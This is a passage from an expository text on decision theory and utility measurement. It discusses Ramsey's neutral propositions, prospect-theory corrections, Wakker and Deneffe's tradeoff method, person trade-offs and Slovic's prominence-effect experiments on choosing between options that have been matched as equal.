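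Ramsey defined neutrality by comparing two possible worlds that differ only in whether the proposition is true. This definition relies on logical atomism, Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory that the world is made up of simple facts, any one of which could change while the others stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept this theory. Jordan Howard Sobel objected that even a trivial proposition, such as that Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head, is not neutral, because in some possible worlds one has bet money on it. Elliott thinks the objection fails on Ramsey's own terms, because the worlds being compared must be the same in every other way, including who wins the bet.

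Elliott has a stronger objection to the usual definition without atomism, on which a proposition is neutral if adding it, or its opposite, to any other proposition makes no difference to how good that other proposition is. Consider the proposition "either the coin lands heads and I get $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins". Adding that the coin lands heads guarantees me $100,000, and adding that it doesn't guarantees me a kick. We can construct a proposition like this for any event that might or might not happen, so no such event is neutral in this sense, or even close to it.

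Bradley, who uses that definition, had defended neutral propositions as a harmless idealisation. His example is a dust storm on Mars, which he says has no effect on his earthly concerns. He also thinks Ramsey assumes much less than Leonard Savage, whose theory most decision theorists follow. Savage assumed that every outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world, but hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot day. Ramsey needed this kind of independence for only a few propositions.

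The comparison with Savage is fair. "Approximately neutral" can mean neutral towards the prizes in the experiment, but Elliott's example shows that it can't mean approximately neutral towards everything. None of the Stanford prizes was "a dollar if ZOJ and a kick if ZEJ", so the coin example doesn't undermine that experiment. Elliott accepts that restricting the definition to the available outcomes blocks his objection. His remaining complaint is that nobody has given a reason to expect every person to have a neutral proposition even in this weaker sense. This matters a good deal for a general theory of belief, but an experimenter can check for neutrality by repeating the swap with each pair of prizes she plans to use.

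### Elliott's construction

Elliott's own method does not need a neutral event, because it uses different prizes of equal value. Ramsey used the same two prizes in both bets, which works only if the event doesn't change how much better one prize is than the other.

In the football example, the ticket is worth 90 if the team wins and only 30 if it loses. The experimenter could add other things to the ticket, such as travel and a hotel, until "ticket and extras after a loss" is as good to the subject as "ticket after a win". She then offers two bets:

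- the ticket if the team wins, the voucher if it loses
- the voucher if the team wins, the ticket and extras if it loses

If the subject is indifferent, then 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20*p* + 90(1 − *p*), so *p* is one half, however much she cares about the match. The experimenter can use the same kind of substitution to compare steps in value, and can use a different half-believed event in each bet.

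The method still assumes that people roughly maximise expected utility. In place of a neutral proposition, Elliott assumes that any two outcomes have substitutes, each as good as the original, and that some half-believed proposition is true in one substitute and false in the other. He calls this assumption reasonably strong. It requires a very large stock of outcomes, and the experimenter has to find the substitutes by matching more outcomes before the main measurement starts, with some error in each match. A die marked with nonsense syllables is easier to use when the prizes are a few cents. Elliott's method would be more useful if the only available events were ones the subject cared about, such as whether her own medical treatment will work.

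## Building a model from a series of indifferences

Ramsey and Elliott measure utility using an event that the subject thinks is as likely to happen as not. Most experimenters use a shorter method. They tell the subject the chances, assume that she weights each outcome by its chance, as expected utility theory requires, and calculate a utility from each indifference. If she weights the chances differently, every utility they calculate is wrong.

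### Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents

An experimenter who wants a subject's utility function for sums up to £2,500 can start by setting *u*(£0) = 0 and *u*(£2,500) = 1. She chooses these two values herself, and then has to find the utilities of the sums in between.

In the certainty-equivalent method, she fixes a gamble and looks for the sure sum that is as good. If the gamble pays the larger of two prizes with probability *p*, indifference means that

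*u*(sure sum) = *p* × *u*(larger prize) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(smaller prize)

With an even chance of £2,500 or nothing, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.5, so the sum the subject names has a utility of 0.5. In the probability-equivalent method, the experimenter fixes all three sums and the subject names the probability *p*. The equation is the same, and when the prizes are £2,500 and nothing, the right-hand side is *p*, so the utility of the sure sum is *p*.

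If a subject follows expected utility and her utility is the square root of money, her answers are consistent whether she is asked for a sum or a chance. The utility of £2,500 is 50, so an even chance of it has an expected utility of 25, which is also the utility of £625. She therefore finds £625 as good as the even chance. If the experimenter instead offers £625 and asks what chance of £2,500 is as good, she says 50%.

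Many people act as though a small chance were larger than it is, and a medium or large chance smaller. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows for this by multiplying utilities by decision weights instead of probabilities. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, use the formula that Tversky and Kahneman later proposed for the weights:

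*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

A γ of 1 means no distortion. Tversky and Kahneman's median value for gains was 0.61, which gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.13. To keep the numbers round, we assume our subject gives an even chance a weight of 0.4, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.57.

Her certainty equivalent for the even chance of £2,500 is now £400, because 0.4 × 50 is 20, the square root of 400. She values money as before, but an experimenter who assumes expected utility records £400, not £625, as the sum with a utility of 0.5, and concludes that extra money loses its appeal for her much faster than it does.

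The two methods also start to give different results. Many experimenters build the whole curve from even chances, so they next ask what sure sum is as good as an even chance of £400 or nothing. Our subject says £64, since 0.4 × 20 is 8, and the experimenter gives £64 a utility of 0.25. If the experimenter instead asks what chance of £2,500 is as good as £64, the subject needs a chance with a weight of 8/50, or 0.16. By the formula that is about 7%, so the experimenter gives £64 a utility of 0.07. Its actual utility is 0.16.

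McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, objected that the conventional methods give utilities that depend on the probabilities in the questions. This seemed to come from the extra appeal of a sure thing, so they proposed comparing one gamble with another. When each question builds on the last answer, any bias also carries forward and can grow.

Distorted probabilities can't explain all of the disagreement. Our subject finds £400 as good as an even chance of £2,500. If the experimenter later asks her what chance of £2,500 is as good as £400, she should say 50%, however badly she distorts probabilities, because the weight she needs is again 0.4. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this test in four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of asking, and found serious inconsistencies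 in every one. Random error could bias the answers, but not in the pattern they observed. They suggest that a subject who is asked for a probability takes the fixed sure sum as her starting point, so she sees the gamble as risking a loss and demands better odds.

If that is right, an experimenter can correct for it. When the sure sum is the starting point, prospect theory gives

*u*(sure sum) = *w*(*p*) / (*w*(*p*) + λ × *w*′(1 − *p*))

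where λ is how much more a loss matters than an equal gain, and *w*′ is the weighting formula for losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values (2.25 for λ and 0.69 for γ in losses), a subject who asks for a 70% chance is revealing a utility of about 0.42, not 0.70. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, corrected the answers from both methods in this way, and the gap between the methods disappeared in their experiment. The median values describe a typical person, though, so a correction that closes the gap for a group may still be well off for one member of it.

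In the 2005 study, Bleichrodt and colleagues had 65 economics students value health states by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Prospect theory fitted the answers better than expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were gambles, which gives some support to McCord and de Neufville's advice.

### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to measure utility without knowing how the subject weights the chances. The experimenter picks an event, two reference outcomes *r* and *R* (with *R* the better), and a starting sum *x*₀. She then looks for the sum *x*₁ that makes these two gambles equally good:

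- *x*₁ if the event happens, *r* if it doesn't
- *x*₀ if the event happens, *R* if it doesn't

The first gamble is worse if the event doesn't happen, so *x*₁ has to be enough better than *x*₀ to make up for it. If the subject gives the event a weight of *w*, her indifference means that

*w* × (*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀)) = (1 − *w*) × (*u*(*R*) − *u*(*r*))

A single answer shows nothing about utility, because *w* is unknown. So the experimenter asks again, with *x*₁ in place of *x*₀, and looks for the sum *x*₂ that restores the balance. This gives

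*w* × (*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)) = (1 − *w*) × (*u*(*R*) − *u*(*r*))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by *w* leaves

*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁) = *u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₀)

The step from *x*₁ to *x*₂ is worth as much as the step from *x*₀ to *x*₁ for any nonzero *w*. The experimenter can add as many steps as she likes in the same way.

Suppose the subject whose utility is the square root of money faces an even chance, with reference outcomes of £100 and £400 and a starting sum of £400. If she correctly gives each outcome a weight of 0.5, the square root of *x*₁ plus 10 must equal 20 plus 20, so *x*₁ is £900. If she gives the better outcome a weight of 0.4, *x*₁ must be more than £900 for her to be indifferent.

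| | Start | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5 | £400 | £900 | £1,600 | £2,500 |
| Square root | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Weight 0.4 | £400 | £1,225 | £2,500 | £4,225 |
| Square root | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |

The distortion increases the steps from 10 to 15, but they are still equal. An experimenter who sees only £400, £1,225, £2,500 and £4,225 can mark them as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and draw the right curve through them. With certainty equivalents, the same distortion turned £625 into £400 and gave her the wrong curve.

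The subject must use the same weight throughout. In modern versions of prospect theory, the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome, and on whether the outcomes are gains or losses. The reference outcomes should therefore both lie below the chain of answers or both above it, and the chain shouldn't mix gains and losses. Ramsey's even-chance bet doesn't guard against changes in weight, and Wakker and Deneffe expect it to make people look too cautious if they underweight an even chance.

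Since the weight cancels, nobody needs to know the probability. The event can be a successful operation or a rise in the market. The experimenter can even describe the chance only as "probably", which subjects may interpret differently, as long as each interprets it the same way every time. If a subject overweights the scale on which they answer, that bias also cancels as long as it is constant.

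The method works without probabilities if a second attribute can serve as the measuring rod. Auriau and colleagues describe this as building a standard sequence, a series of points equally spaced in value. For the two flats, the rod could be the £200 between rents of £800 and £1,000. The subject finds a 20-minute commute at £1,000 as good as a 50-minute commute at £800. The experimenter then asks what commute at £800 would be as good as 50 minutes at £1,000, and repeats the question with each new answer. The linear model predicts answers of 80 and then 110 minutes, and the squared model predicts about 68 and 82. She can see from the answers how the burden of commuting grows before choosing a formula for it.

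Auriau and colleagues also prove that a finite number of such questions can recover the value functions of two people, even if the experimenter isn't told who gave each answer. The proof assumes that each function is made up of straight segments whose endpoints the experimenter knows in advance, and that neither person makes mistakes.

A chain can also test a formula for utility. If utility is a power of money, such as the square root, multiplying the starting sum and the reference outcomes by four multiplies every answer by four. Our subject, given reference outcomes of £400 and £1,600 and a starting sum of £1,600, would then answer £3,600 and £6,400. If her answers don't scale in this way, no power of money describes her utility.

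Once the experimenter has sums equally spaced in utility, she can measure how the subject distorts probabilities. She asks what chance of getting the second answer in the chain, with the starting sum otherwise, is as good as getting the first answer for certain. The first answer is halfway in utility between the starting sum and the second answer, so the chance the subject names has a weight of one half. For our subject, that chance would be about 70%.

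*When are person tradeoffs valid?* (Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt, 2009) did this with lives saved instead of money. Students first said how many lives, *T*, would make an even chance of saving *T* or 70 as good as an even chance of saving 100 or 80. The median answer was 110, and the next step in the chain was 120. The chance that students gave a weight of one half had a median of 50% and a mean of 55%, so most students distorted an even chance only slightly. The researchers excluded 17 of the 113 students because their answers made one option better whatever happened.

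### Wakker and Deneffe's experiments

Wakker and Deneffe tried their method on length of life and on money. The 54 people in the life experiment were doctoral students in economics in Copenhagen, and psychology undergraduates and medical residents in Leiden. They imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and having to choose at once between a common operation and a new one. If they had the first disease, the common operation would give them five more years of life and the new one two. If they had the second, the common operation would give them six, and they filled in how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good. That answer then replaced the six years in the next question. The experimenters gave only a vague hint about how likely each disease was, because they wanted to test the method under difficult conditions.

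After four answers, the same people gave certainty equivalents for even chances between six years and the longest lifespan in their own chain. Twenty of them also said what chance of that longest lifespan, with six years otherwise, would be as good as each of the lifespans between. If they had followed expected utility, all three methods would have agreed. The averages were:

| Utility | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
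|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff method (years) | 6 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Certainty equivalents (years) | | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 | |
| Chance named for the lifespan in the tradeoff row | | 54% | 70% | 88% | |

The certainty equivalents were significantly lower than the lifespans from the tradeoff method, and the chances subjects named were far above the 25%, 50% and 75% that expected utility predicts. Fourteen of the 20 subjects named chances above the predictions all three times, and nobody named chances below them all three times.

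The tradeoff averages exclude thirteen people. Nine couldn't answer, left gaps, or broke the rule that more life is better. For the other four, no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Excluding those four lowers the averages, so Wakker and Deneffe also calculated the averages without the four lowest answers, which raised the average for the last lifespan to 33 years.

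In the money experiment, 14 finance researchers at Mannheim and 28 economics students in Maastricht chose between foreign investments whose return depended on an election. Each chain started at 100,000 marks or guilders, with reference outcomes of 10,000 and 80,000. Among the 36 people with usable answers, the students' chains rose much faster, to an average of about 1.13 million compared with 709,000 for the researchers. After Wakker and Deneffe rescaled each chain to run from 0 to 1, the groups no longer differed.

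On that rescaled line, money reached half its utility 47.5% of the way along by the tradeoff method and 46.2% by certainty equivalents, a difference that could be due to chance. For years of life, the figures were 45.8% and 39.2%. The tradeoff method therefore found similar curves for money and life, although people were clearly more cautious about life in the other tasks. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the extra caution comes from larger departures from expected utility rather than from extra years losing value faster than extra money.

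This reading is plausible, and the differences are in the direction prospect theory predicts. But every subject answered the tradeoff questions first and the probability questions last, so practice or tiredness could have produced part of the gap. The questions were also all hypothetical. In the tradeoff task, 16 of 81 subjects gave equally spaced answers, which could mean that they had linear utility functions or that they were rushing through the questionnaire.

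### Errors and cheating in a chain

A mistake early in a chain affects every later answer. Suppose the subject who weights chances correctly answers £1,000 to the first question when her true answer is £900. The experimenter uses £1,000 in the next question, so her next two answers, though correct for the questions asked, are £1,732 and £2,665 instead of £1,600 and £2,500. The experimenter then treats the sums as equally spaced in utility, although the first step is 16% larger than the others.

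Small random errors build up more slowly because they partly cancel. If each answer has an independent error of the same typical size in utility, the typical error after *n* answers is √*n* times the typical error after one. Wakker and Deneffe therefore expect the ninth value to be about three times as uncertain as the first. Errors that are always in the same direction don't cancel. If our subject overstated every answer by 5%, the third would be about 12% too high.

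Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking a chain by measuring it again with different reference outcomes. Suppose the correct chain is £400, £900 and £1,600. The experimenter asks what sum makes an even chance of £400 or that sum as good as an even chance of £900 or nothing, and the subject says £100. She should then also be indifferent between an even chance of £900 or £100 and an even chance of £1,600 or nothing. The subject who slipped and said £1,000 would name £135 instead of £100. With nothing and £135 as the reference outcomes, the next step after £1,000 would be £1,870, not the £1,732 in her chain, and the experimenter would know that something had gone wrong.

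A subject playing for real money has a reason to overstate her answers, because each sum she names becomes a prize in the next question. Suppose the experimenter pays out one question at random by the BDM rule, drawing the open prize evenly from £0 to £5,000 and giving the subject the fixed option if the draw is below her figure and the gamble otherwise. Her true answer to the first question is £900, but she says £2,000. She loses out if the draw falls between the two, because she gets the fixed £400 when she would prefer the gamble. But the fixed option in the next question is now an even chance of £2,000 or £400, instead of £900 or £400.

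If utility is the square root of money, the lie lowers the average utility she gets from the first question by 0.9 and raises what she gets from the second by 3.3, so she gains nearly four times as much as she loses. The experimenter records £2,000 as one step of utility above £400, when it is about two and a half steps above.

Wakker and Deneffe avoided this by not paying people based on their answers, which also removed a reason to think hard about them. With the sealed envelopes of Johnson and colleagues, an experimenter could pay people without giving them a reason to lie.

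### Using a second delay to choose between models

As with the flats, a second indifference can decide between two formulas that fit the first one equally well. Suppose a subject finds £66.50 now as good as £100 in a year. The hyperbolic model fits this with a *k* of about 0.504. So does the exponential model, in which a payment loses the same proportion of its value every year, here 33.5%. The experimenter can separate them by asking about £100 in two years:

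- exponential: 100 × 0.665² = £44.20
- hyperbolic: 100 / (1 + 2 × 0.504) = £49.80

The hyperbolic figure is higher because, on that model, the second year of waiting costs proportionally less than the first.

The first answer doesn't need to be very exact. If a bisection stops with the indifference point between £65 and £68, exponential discounting predicts a second answer of £42.25 to £46.24, and hyperbolic discounting predicts £48.15 to £51.52. These ranges don't overlap. A second answer of £47 would fall between them and count against both models.

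Both predictions also assume that each extra pound adds the same utility. If the subject's utility is instead the square root of money, the exponential prediction stays at £44.20, but the hyperbolic one falls to £47.40. An answer of £47.40 therefore counts against hyperbolic discounting if utility is linear but supports it if utility is the square root of money, and these questions don't measure utility. The experimenter could measure it first with a tradeoff chain, if she is willing to assume that the subject values money in gambles and delayed money in the same way.

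### A chain that doesn't multiply: trade-offs between patients

Health researchers use indifferences to find out how bad people think illnesses are. In a person trade-off, the subject says how many people a programme would have to cure of one condition to do as much good as curing 10 people of a worse one. If the subject says that curing 20 people of condition B is as good as curing 10 of condition A, they judge A to be twice as bad as B. If they say that curing 30 people of condition C is as good as curing 10 of B, they judge B to be three times as bad as C. A must then be six times as bad as C in their view, so they should find curing 60 people of C as good as curing 10 of A.

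*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (Ubel et al., 1996) surveyed economics students about which patients a health service should treat, and found that their answers didn't multiply like this. The same treatment came out as ten times more beneficial in one comparison and a hundred times more beneficial in others. In *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu et al., 2001), the direct comparison between the best and worst conditions was less extreme than the two smaller comparisons implied. A subject who says "ten times" whenever one condition is clearly worse would produce this result, because the two smaller comparisons would multiply to a hundred while the direct comparison would give only ten.

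Fairness might explain the inconsistency. Someone who thinks that every patient deserves an equal chance of treatment, or that the sickest should always come first, will pay little attention to how much worse one condition is than another. Baron and colleagues tested this by asking 20 people, mostly students, how many times as bad one condition was as another, a question that doesn't involve choosing between patients. On average, they rated blindness in one eye 0.138 times as bad as blindness in both, and blindness in both 0.174 times as bad as being blind and deaf. Multiplying these implies that blindness in one eye is 0.024 times as bad as being blind and deaf, but when subjects compared those two conditions directly, the average was 0.106, more than four times as large. Baron and colleagues think that subjects start from one condition and adjust too little for the difference. Fairness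 may add to the inconsistency when patients are at stake, but the inconsistency doesn't depend on it.

Baron and colleagues then tried to train people to be more consistent. An interviewer showed 22 subjects where their answers didn't multiply together as they should, and asked whether they could make them consistent and still give their true opinions. Nearly all were willing to try. The average inconsistency in their patient trade-offs fell from 1.06 to 0.46 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect consistency. In a further experiment with 60 students, those who practised on one kind of question also became more consistent on another kind that nobody had corrected, while an untrained group didn't improve. This suggests that the training taught them more than how to fix the arithmetic.

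Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. Suppose a subject thinks A is four times as bad as B and B is nine times as bad as C, but always reports the square root of the ratio she has in mind. She says A is twice as bad as B, B is three times as bad as C, and A is six times as bad as C, though she thinks A is 36 times as bad as C. Her answers are consistent, since two times three is six, but they are all too small. An experimenter would need to ask another kind of question to detect the error.

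Doctor and colleagues worked out what other conditions must hold for a trade-off to measure the value of health. One is that improvements add up. Suppose one patient is in poor health and another is in fair health. Raising the first to fair and the second to good should be as good as raising the first to good and leaving the second in fair health, since either way one patient ends in fair health and the other in good. A clear majority of their students preferred to help both patients. The standard calculation cannot account for that preference because it treats the value of a cure as the difference between two states of health.

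## Asking for a choice between options already made equal

An experimenter who has made two options equal can still ask the subject to choose between them. Suppose the subject who finds the two flats equally good when Flat 2 costs £1,000 has to sign a lease today. If Flat 2 cost £900 and she took it, the £100 saving would explain her choice, and the experimenter would learn nothing about how she decides when neither flat is better. At £1,000 neither flat is better, so she either picks more or less at random or decides on some basis other than the flats' overall value.

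In the early 1970s, most theories of choice implied that she would pick at random. In these theories, the chance of choosing one option over another depended only on the two options' utilities, so equal utilities should produce an even split. The psychologist Frank Restle thought this would hold even for options as different as two vacations, as long as their total value was similar.

Slovic doubted it. He drew on Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, in which a car buyer might first rule out every car without automatic transmission, then every car over $4,000, and so on until one is left. This kind of rule requires no trade-offs and is easy to explain to other people. Slovic predicted that people who can't choose between two options on overall value will look for a similarly simple reason, and take the option that is better on the more important attribute. If the subject cares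 more about her commute than her rent, Slovic would expect her to take Flat 2, and to take it again if asked next week.

### Baseball players and gift packages

Slovic tested the prediction in four experiments, which he reported in 1974 and published in a journal the following year. In the first, 41 male students at the University of Michigan compared two baseball players on batting average (how often a player gets a hit when he bats) and home runs, and filled in a missing number to make the players equally valuable to their teams. They also equated two teams, one with a better record against the first-place team and the other with a better record against the last-place team.

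Three weeks later, the students ranked four players and four teams, including the pairs they had equated. They did this again a week after that, with different players and teams making up the fours. In every session they also made many unrelated judgments, so that they would be less likely to recognise the pairs. Slovic had asked 14 other people which of the two batting figures mattered more, and 12 said the batting average. He thought it obvious that beating the best team mattered more than beating the worst. The numbers of students were:

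| | Favoured the more important attribute twice | Once each way | Favoured the less important attribute twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| Teams | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected if students ranked at random | 10.25 | 20.5 | 10.25 |

The students' consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. A student who filled in the wrong number would actually have preferred one of the players, and would have ranked him higher both times even if the student normally settled ties by tossing a coin. However, random mistakes should favour each player about equally often, so the 28 students who ranked the same player higher twice should have divided about 14 to 14. The actual split was 22 to 6.

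In the second experiment, 101 students at the University of Oregon equated ten pairs of options, rated some jobs as a filler task, and then chose between the options in each pair. A week later, they divided 100 points between the two attributes of each pair by importance, and chose again. On average, 78% of first-round choices went to the option that was better on the attribute the student rated as more important. The figure ranged from 64% for the athletes to 88% for the gift packages, and the percentages were almost the same in the second round.

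The tendency was generally stronger when one attribute mattered much more than the other. The more important attribute averaged 73 points for gift packages and 58 for athletes. But the relationship was loose. The more important attribute also averaged 58 points for car tyres, yet 79% of choices favoured it. For television commercials it averaged 68 points, and only 68% of choices favoured it.

These results also count against the idea that students settle each tie by picking one attribute at random, with odds set by their own ratings, and taking the option that is better on it. The ratings average about 65 points for the more important attribute, so students who chose this way would favour it about 65% of the time and repeat their earlier choices about 54% of the time. But 80% of the choices were the same a week later. Some of this consistency could come from memory, because the students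 had only ten pairs to remember.

A bigger worry is that the students rated the attributes after they had made their first choices, so a student who had picked the more accurate typist might have given accuracy more points for that reason. This would inflate the 78%, but it can't explain the result of the first experiment, in which other people had judged the importance of the batting figures.

### Choosing between points on the same curve

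In his third experiment, Slovic had 14 male smokers draw indifference curves for cigarettes and money, to answer MacCrimmon and Siu's objections to matching. He took pairs of points from each subject's own curves and mixed them with an equal number of random pairs. Two or three days after drawing the curves, the subjects chose one bundle from each pair, knowing that they would actually receive one of their choices. Slovic expected them to take the bundle with more money.

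He excluded the five subjects who had overvalued the reference bundle. Of the other nine, five chose the bundle with more money significantly more often than chance, between 75% and 96% of the time. A sixth had a favourite bundle on each curve, the one with the second-largest sum of money, and chose the bundle with more money in every comparison that didn't include that favourite. A seventh chose the bundle with more cigarettes 16 times out of 20. The last two split their choices about evenly, and one of them said afterwards that he had been choosing at random.

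Together, the nine subjects chose the money 69% of the time. Slovic had good reason to exclude the other five subjects, since their curves didn't mark points of indifference. But only five of the 14 people he recruited clearly behaved as he predicted, and the exclusions show that a subject can draw a curve in the wrong place even after a lot of practice.

A curve in the wrong place can produce the pattern Slovic was looking for. Suppose a smoker values a pack at 40 cents but draws his curve as though it were worth 50. On his curve, four packs and $2.40 are as good as $4.40 in cash. When he has to choose, the first bundle is worth only $4.00 to him, so he takes the $4.40. In every pair on the curve, he will choose the option with more cash because he prefers it, not to break a tie.

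### Were the options really equal?

Slovic raised the same doubt about all three experiments. People may give the more important attribute too little weight when they equate options, and then correct this when they choose. In the flat example, the subject may really value a minute of commuting time at £10, although she values it at only £6.67 when she has to name a rent. Flat 2 would then be equal to Flat 1 at a rent of £1,100. At £1,000 it is £100 better, so she chooses it.

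Slovic rotated which number was missing in the first two experiments, but this doesn't answer the objection, because rotation can't cancel a bias that always works against the more important attribute.

In the fourth experiment, Slovic asked 11 staff members at the Oregon Research Institute, all of whom were typists or relied on them, to imagine hiring one of two candidates. Typist A was faster, and Typist B's pages looked better. The participants did not equate the candidates themselves. Slovic told them to assume that B's advantage in quality exactly offset A's advantage in speed, so that they considered the two equal in overall typing ability. Ten of the 11 chose B.

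This removes errors in matching, because the subjects did no matching. But they had to believe the stipulation, and some apparently didn't. One said that other people would see the quality of a page but would never know how quickly somebody had typed it. Someone who thinks quality matters more than speed for that reason may not accept that the two typists are equal.

Slovic noticed this and interviewed six more typists so that he could correct them when they drifted from the assumption. Five chose B, and one refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin. In the interview he printed, the subject says that B isn't really all that slow, is probably more intelligent, and would bring more imagination to the job. As she makes these points, the interviewer repeats that both typists are acceptable and that the differences between them count, asks her to assume that the job is nearly all typing,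 and finally tells her that she is exaggerating B's advantage and should take the two as equal. She still chooses B. When he asks whether quality is so important that speed can't offset it, she says yes, in her experience, but then concedes that a large enough difference in speed could make up for it. Asked about tossing a coin, she says, "It just wouldn't be my way of solving a problem."

The interview fits Slovic's idea that people look for a reason and avoid chance. But the subject keeps denying the equality she has agreed to assume, so her choice could equally be an ordinary preference for B. The wording of the stipulation also allows this, because two people can have equal typing ability while one is the better hire. The fourth experiment shows that people can favour the more important attribute even without a faulty match. It doesn't show that the matches in the other experiments were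 sound, and it involved only one decision and 17 people who worked in the same building.

An experiment in which the right answer is known would be a better test of whether matching underweights the important attribute. The closest is the study of ski trips, and its results are the opposite of what the objection requires. Business students overweighted the most important attribute when they matched and slightly underweighted it when they chose. However, that attribute was always the one they filled in, so scale compatibility probably caused the overweighting. The students were also working from a chart of somebody else's preferences.

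### Weights that change with the question

The objection assumes that the subject has one true trade-off, and that either matching or choosing measures it wrongly. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic drop that assumption. They compare the usual view of preference to weighing objects on a pan balance. Each object has a definite mass, so any sound method of weighing should put the objects in the same order. Procedure invariance is the equivalent assumption for preferences, and they argue that it is false because the weight people give an attribute depends partly on the task.

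In their contingent weighting model, the value of an option with two attributes is

α × *f*(first attribute) + β × *g*(second attribute)

where *f* and *g* turn the levels of the attributes into values and are the same in every task. The weights α and β are different for choosing and for matching. If the first attribute is the more important one, the model predicts that α/β will be larger in choice than in matching. This is the prominence effect.

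For the flats, *f* and *g* are minutes and pounds, and the ratio of the weights is the value of a minute to the subject, in pounds. Suppose the ratio is £6.67 when she matches and £10 when she chooses. When matching, she says that a rent of £1,000 for Flat 2 would make the flats equal. When she chooses, Flat 2 has a burden of £1,000 + £200 = £1,200, and Flat 1 has a burden of £800 + £500 = £1,300. She therefore chooses Flat 2, and would do so at any rent below £1,100.

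This differs from breaking ties in favour of the more important attribute. A subject who only breaks ties would take Flat 2 at £1,000, but if its rent rose to £1,010 she would take Flat 1, because the flats would no longer be equal. Slovic was unsure in 1974 which he had found. Ease of justification might sway people only when they value the options equally, or it might sometimes lead them to reject the option they value more. As an example of the second possibility, he cited Zero Defects, a campaign to reduce faulty work that more than 12,000 firms adopted. The principle that employees should do a job right the first time was easy to defend. But as quality rose, productivity fell and firms missed their deadlines, and many dropped the programme.

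Tversky and colleagues provide better evidence, using options that were far from equal for most people. In one problem, Israel's government could adopt one of two road safety programmes. The first would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 people dying in traffic accidents. The second would cost $12 million and leave 570 dying. When people chose between them, 67% took the first. Other people saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme at $55 million.

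Suppose someone says that the first programme would be as good as the second if the first cost $20 million. At that price it saves 70 more lives for an extra $8 million, so she is willing to pay about $114,000 a life. At $55 million, each extra life would cost about $614,000, so she should choose the second programme. To choose the first, she would have to give lives more than five times as much weight relative to money as she did when matching. A tie-breaking rule can't explain that choice, because by her own figures the programmes aren't close to equal. Different groups did the two tasks, though, so the comparison shows that the groups disagreed, not that any particular person changed her mind.

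The two accounts also make different predictions when an experimenter has used choices to equate the options. If people use one set of weights whenever they choose, an indifference point found through choices already includes the extra weight, and later choices between the same options should split evenly. If people have a rule for breaking ties, later choices should still favour one option. Slovic's smokers provide a partial test. They made a series of choices to narrow down where each curve lay, and five of the nine still favoured the money. But they drew the final curve by eye, which is closer to matching than to choosing.

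### Where the extra weight comes from

Matching may make people weight attributes more evenly because they can't answer without working out a trade-off. *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals* (Selart, Boe and Gärling, 1999) measured this in 32 students at Göteborg University, using imaginary medical treatments scored out of 100 for effectiveness and for pain relief. If Treatment A scored 35 for pain relief and 30 for effectiveness, and Treatment B scored 30 for pain relief, a student might say that B's effectiveness would have to be 33. Three points of effectiveness then make up for five of pain relief, so effectiveness has 5/3 (about 1.7) times the weight of pain relief.

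The students also rated how much they would like to receive single treatments. Among those who had no further information about the treatments, the average weight ratio was 1.85 in matching and 4.25 in the ratings. Selart and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the form of the question with the form of the answer. Matching requires people to state how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of the other, whereas people who choose or rate give a single response and can reach it by attending mostly to the attribute they care about most.

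The average weight ratio in matching ranged from 1.35 to 3.47 depending on which of the four numbers was missing, so an experimenter who compares matching with another task needs to know which kind of matching she used. Selart and colleagues then repeated Slovic's procedure with another 32 students, who equated treatments that differed in how well they worked and how likely they were to work. Minutes later, the students chose between the treatments with their own numbers filled in. They gave more weight to the probability when matching, and still more when choosing and rating.

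*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* similarly reports that people gave more weight to the more important attribute, such as quality rather than price, when they chose an option or said how strongly they preferred it than when they matched options or put a money value on them. The weight they gave it in ratings fell in between. Whether people have to give a quantity therefore seems to matter more than whether they are making a choice.

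Changing the weights may not describe all of these differences. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people either how attractive a gamble was or how much they would pay for it, and the ranking of the gambles depended on the question. Contingent weighting didn't fit the answers. They propose that the question changes how people combine the attributes. For example, someone might multiply the prize by the chance of winning when she names a price but add her separate impressions of the two when she gives a rating, and no pair of weights would turn one rule into the other.

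### Choosing which patients to help

The prominence effect is more troubling when the options are groups of patients. Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, asked 1,007 people on two Swedish campuses to imagine that their job was to evaluate medical projects. One dilemma compared two otherwise identical projects, one for female patients and one for male patients. Some participants filled in how many patients one project would have to treat to be as attractive as the other, which treated 100. Others filled in the chance of survival it would have to offer.

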